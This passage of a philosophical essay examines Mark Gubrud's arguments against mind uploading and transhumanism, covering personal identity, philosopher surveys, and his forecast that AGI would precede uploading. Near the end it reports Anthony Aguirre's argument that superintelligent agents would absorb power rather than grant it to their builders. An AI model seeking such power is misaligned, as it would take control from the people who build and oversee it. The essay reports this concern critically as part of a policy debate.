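Gubrud could accept this and say that they fall, since he thought destroying the brain was fatal "regardless of how fast it is done". Wiley and Koene also partly support his charge of dualism. They describe minds as "entirely nonphysical and nonspatial" and allow that this may imply property dualism, the view that a physical thing such as a brain has some nonphysical properties.

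Olson gives a reason to think that speed does matter. A material thing can change all its parts over time, as living bodies do, but it cannot change them all at once. Nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. This would rule out scan-and-copy but leave some room for gradual replacement, which is roughly the position Torres had tentatively taken in 2010. Olson doubts that anyone accepts gradual replacement and rejects the all-at-once kind. He thinks that we are probably organisms, and he finds it absurd to say that a computer was once a microscopic embryo. That would seem to count against gradual replacement as well.

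### What there is reason to care about

Olson considers the trouble with multiple copies only a symptom of this deeper obstacle. He compares uploading to the resurrection of the dead. The existence of a next world full of people like us would not explain how someone whose body lies destroyed in the grave could get there, just as the existence of conscious computers would not explain how a human being could become one. He illustrates the difficulty with two societies that have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain and would have to do exactly the same thing to achieve different aims. The British want to question a replica, because they think the man himself has suffered enough, while the Austrians want to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract tourists.

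Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is to treat a person as a series of stages over time. On this view, if a machine makes two copies of someone, there were two people all along, who shared their earlier stages as two railway lines share a stretch of track. This avoids the contradiction that Gubrud found in the copies. But it also makes such series easy to assemble, including one that runs from a man's birth until midnight and then continues as his neighbour. Some further relation is needed to determine which series count as persons. An attractive candidate is people's concern for their own future, but that leads back to the question Gubrud never answered for Carl.

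Olson tests whether uploading preserves what matters by imagining that criminals have kidnapped him. They will scan his brain without harming it, create a computer person from the scan, and then torture either that person or the man with Olson's body, whichever he chooses. If uploading preserved what matters, a selfish man would not care which one they tortured, but Olson would much rather it were the computer person. He admits that he is not very confident in this reaction. Still, the thought experiment gives Gubrud's side an argument, whereas Gubrud had mostly repeated that the brain would be gone.

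Walker supports the opposite view with a case in which someone is about to have a stroke that will destroy many of their memories and much of their intelligence. Aliens offer to make a healthy replica, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Walker says most people he asked would rather the replica survived, even though he stipulates that the choice is selfish. He gives no numbers, and people may find it hard to disregard their families as he asks. He explains the preference through his distinction between types and tokens. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in printed copies, and Walker thinks the person would survive in the replica in the same way.

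Gubrud had drawn much the same distinction in his argument with Cannell, who described a patient who loses every memory and starts a new life abroad. Cannell called this a new person. Gubrud said she was the same woman without her memory, and distinguished "what I'm like" from which particular person I am. When Cannell asked whether he would rather lose all his memories or his body, Gubrud said the first "feels like death" and the second, if it included the brain, "is certainly death". He answers well on identity, but he also concedes that a person can keep a living body and lose nearly everything they wanted to keep it for.

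Carl had told Gubrud to look at a survey of professional philosophers on Parfit's teleporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a replica from new matter. Gubrud replied, "I'm sure 4 out of 5 theologians believe in God, too." The survey gave neither of them much support. *What philosophers believe today* (Hicks, 2013) lists the 2009 results as 36.2% for survival, 31.1% for death and 32.7% for other answers.

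Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death in the 2020 survey. They warn against comparing these figures directly with the earlier ones, because the 2020 survey covered a wider group and the figures leave out people who skipped the question. Among comparable departments, the change in opinion on the teleporter question was not one of the ten largest.

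The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of roughly a thousand philosophers who answered, 27.5% said the person would survive and 54.2% said the person would die. This is a clearer majority for Gubrud's conclusion, though not necessarily for his reasons. Some who chose death may have doubted that the emulation would have a mind at all, a doubt Gubrud did not share. In the same survey, 67.1% said there is no understanding in Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about running a program that answers questions in Chinese.

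## Gubrud's case against replacing humanity

Gubrud thought transhumanists make the same mistake about humanity that advocates of uploading make about persons. "Transhumanism itself is uploading writ large", he wrote in his 2010 essay. Advocates of uploading believe that a person has an essence, such as a pattern, that could leave the body and continue in a machine. Gubrud said that transhumanists similarly assume an "essence of humanity" that exists apart from living human beings, survives any change to the human form, and could pass to the products of technology. If there is no such essence, machines that replaced us would be something other than humanity, and humanity would have ended.

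Gubrud saw a sign of this in the movement's vocabulary. In the 1980s and 1990s, he wrote, people called the procedure "downloading". They imagined keeping a backup file and, after an accident, loading it into a cloned body, so human life was still the aim. Later "downloading" became "uploading", and existing as a program began to seem better than being alive. Gubrud thought transhumanism had by then made technology an end in itself, when it should be a tool for human ends.

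The charge fits Moravec, who wrote of machines carrying on the human heritage with or without uploaded humans. But the step from persons to the species is weaker than Gubrud made it sound. His best argument against uploading was that one man cannot be two copies. This does not apply to a species, because a lineage can split in two without contradiction. A species also outlives all its members and changes over time. And machines could replace humanity without anyone taking a brain apart, if people had fewer children while machines multiplied. The comparison still supports the more modest point that a machine does not become human just because people call it our continuation.

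### Transhumanism without uploading

Torres read Gubrud as arguing that transhumanism fails because uploading fails, and replied that no account of transhumanism in the literature makes it depend on uploading. Hopkins, for example, was a transhumanist who thought uploading would not work. Torres quoted Kyle Munkittrick, another critic of the essay, who said Gubrud's strategy was "like arguing we can't ever cure cancer because cold fusion is impossible." Simon Dufour, commenting under the rebuttal, listed what would remain if uploading failed, including artificial intelligence, robotic arms and direct connections between brains and the internet.

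Some of Gubrud's commenters said that transhumanism was older than the idea of uploading. Kurt, who had belonged to the movement in the 1980s, said it grew out of the L-5 Society, a group interested in settling space, and people who hoped to extend life or preserve the dead by freezing them. They wanted to cure ageing and leave the Earth, and he remembered nobody talking about uploading. Another commenter pointed to Robert Ettinger's *Man Into Superman* (1972), which does not mention it either.

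Gubrud called Kurt's history "just one thread of the loom". He thought Eric Drexler's nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation* had given uploading a big boost, without proposing it, by describing computers far faster than brains and the rebuilding of bodies molecule by molecule. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, helped Gubrud's case when he wrote that younger transhumanists were more or less expected to support uploading, especially in California.

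Gubrud replied to Torres that he had explained what "uploading writ large" meant, and he repeated the passage about the essence of humanity. On this reading, transhumanism shares an error with uploading but does not depend on it. That answers Munkittrick's joke, since cancer research and cold fusion share no error, but it does not quite justify the claim in the essay's title that transhumanism won't work.

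Torres then objected, more persuasively, that the whole idea of transhumanism is to "transcend" our humanity, so it is doubtful that transhumanists think its essence would be preserved. Someone who openly says that posthumans would not be human, and wants them anyway, has made no mistake about essences. Gubrud could still call this "an upside-down morality", as he did in the essay, but that is a different complaint. Not every transhumanist expected humans to disappear, either. David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, was due to tell the 2010 H+ Summit that Kurzweil's idea of a voluntary mass exit for *Homo sapiens* was "sociologically implausible to say the least".

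Whether transhumanists need uploading depends on how far they want to go. Curing ageing does not require it. But David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either through gradual replacement or by scanning the brain into a computer. Transhumanists with that ambition cannot avoid the problem of personal identity.

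### Wanting to become posthuman

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues more carefully against this radical kind of transhumanism. He grants that technology could reproduce the workings of a nervous system and that the result would be conscious. But he finds that the usual reasons for wanting to become such a being contradict the usual reasons for thinking it possible.

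Weir borrows Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of personal identity. On the intuitive view, whether a future person will be you is a deep fact with a yes-or-no answer, which may require something like an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, which includes pattern identity, a person survives as a nation does. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity someone demands, and any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

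Parfit argued that if the revisionary view is right, personal survival does not matter in the way people suppose. Suppose a single upload of your psychology would count as you. Making a second would then end your existence, because you cannot be both, even though the second changes nothing about the first. Parfit asked, "How can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that it is reasonable to care somewhat that somebody will have your memories and carry out your plans, but not that this person will be you.

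Transhumanists usually want to become posthuman because they would escape death and enjoy a far better life. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is signed "Your Possible Future Self". Weir argues that this appeal makes sense only on the intuitive view. But when transhumanists explain how they could survive the change, they rely on the revisionary view that a person lasts as long as certain patterns do. He calls this switch "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch".

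A transhumanist could keep the revisionary view and insist that survival matters anyway. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined a lover of cubes who learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. This person should keep valuing cubes and start valuing such solids, and Sosa thought people should likewise value whatever continuity their identity turns out to consist of. Weir replies with the example of someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person can reasonably decide that amethyst is worth less than they thought.

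The other option is to accept the intuitive view and argue that people would survive the operation. Chalmers does this with the kind of stepwise replacement that Schneider had used against pattern identity. He reasons that the patient survives when silicon replaces the first 1% of the brain, and that every later step is effectively the same, so the patient survives them all. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the neurons' work, but Weir points out that this difference helps only if doing the same work preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir adds that believers in an afterlife can rely on God to get them there, whereas transhumanists have only technology, which cannot track a soul.

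Weir's argument partly supports Gubrud's charge that transhumanists secretly believe in souls. It shows that their hopes, though not their theory of survival, rely on something very like a soul. But the argument is also a problem for Gubrud, who bases identity on nothing more than the continuous life of a body. Parfit's reasoning applies to bodily continuity as well as psychological continuity, so Gubrud should also care less about his own survival. He told a commenter named Luke that his evolved "programming" made him fear death and avoid having his brain disassembled. That explains the fear without justifying it, and a transhumanist could give the same explanation for wanting to live for ever. The explanation also suggests a weakness in the amethyst example, since people who have never believed in a soul still dread dying.

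Weir also considers whether transhumanists could defend their view by no longer promising personal survival. Bostrom has suggested that people might be satisfied if parts of themselves flourished in a being that no longer counted as the same person. Weir replies that anyone who values such continuity has reason to change as little as possible, so this version of transhumanism would be much less radical. His reply does not answer someone who simply thinks that posthumans would be better than humans and should inherit the world. That view does not depend on personal identity, so to answer it Gubrud needed a reason for humanity to continue.

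### Living bodies and their tools

Gubrud opposed replacing humanity on humanist grounds. He told Anissimov that transhumanists look outside the human community for meaning and moral order, and find it in "a great story of Evolution, Intelligence, and Destiny". He compared this to the world view before Copernicus. He said humanists understand that the universe is random and that people bring their own meanings to it, and that they treasure humanity and nature and use technology to protect them. He wrote to another commenter, "I am my body, my body is my soul". He said he did not want to die too soon, and that he wanted his children to live and have children of their own in a world that technology had not taken over.

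Most of this is a statement of value, as Gubrud acknowledged when he wrote, "This really is a debate about human values and the future of humanity". He also argued that a human being is a living body, but he did not derive the importance of humanity from that claim, and it is hard to see how he could have. If people bring their own meanings to a random universe, transhumanists can bring different ones. Anissimov agreed that there was no cosmic source of meaning and said that he too treasured humanity and nature, but as fuzzy, developing categories that have to be nurtured to grow.

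Anissimov also denied that transhumanists value technology for its own sake. He said they see it as a tool for opening up new possibilities, though he regarded AI less as a technology than as "a new kind of mind". Gubrud asked what difference that made. It was a good question, because people can judge a tool by what it does for them, but a mind may have goals of its own. Anyone who wants AI to flourish as a mind has accepted an aim beyond human benefit, as Gubrud had accused transhumanists of doing.

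More accused Gubrud of confusing "human" with "person". Philosophers often use "person" for any being with certain mental abilities, such as self-awareness, whatever it is made of, so if a machine can be a mind, perhaps it can also be a person. Gubrud had said that all human beings are essentially made of human flesh, and Torres objected that this does not settle whether an upload would be conscious or the same individual.

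Gubrud proposed asking every English speaker what the word "person" brings to mind. He expected them to think of a man, a woman or perhaps a child, and not a robot, a corporation or "a creature from Arcturus". He called equivocation transhumanism's "favorite device", and described it as exploiting or inventing ambiguity in a word so that an audience accepts arguments it would otherwise reject. He thought transhumanists used it to erase the distinctions between therapy and enhancement, human and tool, and life and non-life. In reply, More said that philosophers had drawn the distinction between humans and persons, and that almost all of them accept it.

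The poll would not have shown what Gubrud wanted, because few people asked to think of a bird will picture a penguin, though penguins are birds. Gubrud also relied on the distinction between humans and persons himself. When Dufour imagined uploaded experts teaching for 200 years, Gubrud replied that uploads should not be made because they would be "creepy animated ghosts" with "a credible claim to human rights". Something that is not human but has a claim to such rights is roughly what More meant by a non-human person. Still, the charge of equivocation is fair against anyone who promises that humanity will survive but means only that some kind of person will.

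Several commenters thought medical implants had already blurred the line between human and machine. One, doubtertom, listed pacemakers, artificial limbs and brain implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease as exceptions to Gubrud's definition. Gubrud replied, "Cochlear implants and prosthetic arms are not human. The people who use them are." People make and use tools, he said, and some tools are inside the skin. He thought it made no difference if a patient regarded an implant as part of herself, because it was still not made of human flesh.

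This answer is sound for a cochlear implant, which sends signals to a living brain. It gets harder to apply as devices take over more of the brain's work, because they then do part of the thinking that makes their owner a user of tools. Once devices have gradually replaced the whole brain, there is no user apart from the devices. Gubrud would have said that the human had died by then, but the distinction between users and tools cannot be used to determine when.

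As a comparison, Anissimov wrote in the thread that people viewed homosexuals as abominations for most of history, and that some places now respect them as human beings. He said transgender people were still pushing at the boundaries of humanity while religious conservatives recoiled. Jake Cannell later added that most ancient cultures had counted only males of particular lineages as persons, and that transhumanism aims to change the concept of a person again.

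Gubrud answered that gay and transgender people "have always been with us", and that comparing their oppression with an aversion to "cyborgization" trivialised it. When Cannell pressed him, he said he opposed autonomous technology that threatened humanity's future, and asked whether Cannell equated this with sexism and racism. Part of this is a good argument, because everyone whom those societies excluded was made of human cells, so Gubrud's definition would have included them all. Refusing to build a new kind of being also wrongs nobody in the way that mistreating an existing person does. But the comparison would be stronger once conscious machines existed, especially since Gubrud granted that uploads could claim rights. He also weakened his reply by hoping that virtual reality would let people explore "cross-gender fantasies" without "a crude mutilation of the body", which was the sort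 of recoil from a chosen change to the body that Anissimov had described.

### The destroyer and the savior

Gubrud also had a practical objection that did not depend on his definition of a human being. In the argument under Torres's rebuttal, he predicted that "the destroyer (AGI)" would arrive well before "the savior (uploading)", if uploading ever arrived at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, had been part of his 1997 warning about an arms race. If he was right about the order, nobody could escape the danger by becoming a machine first, and he dismissed "merging with technology" for that reason.

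He gave engineering reasons for the order. An exact simulation of natural neurons would be hard to build and inefficient to run, and even a very sophisticated one would eventually diverge from what the living cells would have done. A brain scan might realistically capture a simpler model, a map of which neurons connect to which. But Gubrud expected a mind built from such a map to seem "tinny" and perhaps to break down quickly, because it would lack the subtler processes inside cells that support learning and keep a network in balance. It would be much easier to take a few principles from the brain and put them into faster hardware. He considered a leading candidate for this hardware to be a brain-like chip made with memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them.

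In the comments on Gubrud's essay, Kurt doubted that AI would arrive in less than three or four decades. Gubrud replied that he would be surprised if, 30 years later, in 2040, there were no systems that could do anything a human can, including act convincingly like one.

According to a reader's comment on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expected the reverse order, believing that people would map the human mind in enough detail before they could build an equivalent system from scratch. Some advocates of uploading shared Gubrud's fear. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101* says that many of them worry that self-improving AI will race ahead before humanity can come along, and it denies that they are motivated by love of technology or contempt for the flesh. They concluded that uploading was urgent, while Gubrud thought it would come too late.

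As of late 2026, events have followed the order Gubrud predicted. Nobody has uploaded a human being, while AI has advanced far enough for industry leaders to say that AGI is here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into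 days* (2026).

Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI, and Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it was confined to technical papers. Gubrud's 1997 definition required the ability to replace people in nearly any industrial or military task, which neither a puzzle test nor a proof measures. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But Gubrud's forecast, which allowed until 2040, now looks cautious.

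Gubrud was also right about the general method, since today's leading models use artificial neural networks, which borrow a few principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. He was wrong about the hardware, because these models run on conventional digital chips, not memristors. His engineering reasons explain why AGI would come first, but they do not show that it would be a "destroyer". For that prediction he relied on his older worries about weapons and loss of control. When a commenter asked how to prevent such an outcome, Gubrud offered no plan in the thread.

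Prominent figures now disagree about whether AI should replace humans. Daniel Faggella, who organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor", argues that advanced AI should eventually take over from humanity if it is worthy. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, opposes this. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. A later essay announced on his website argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their builders. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", he says in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Institute lists among its open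 letters, likewise rejects replacing humans in ever more roles and calls for trustworthy AI that amplifies human potential.
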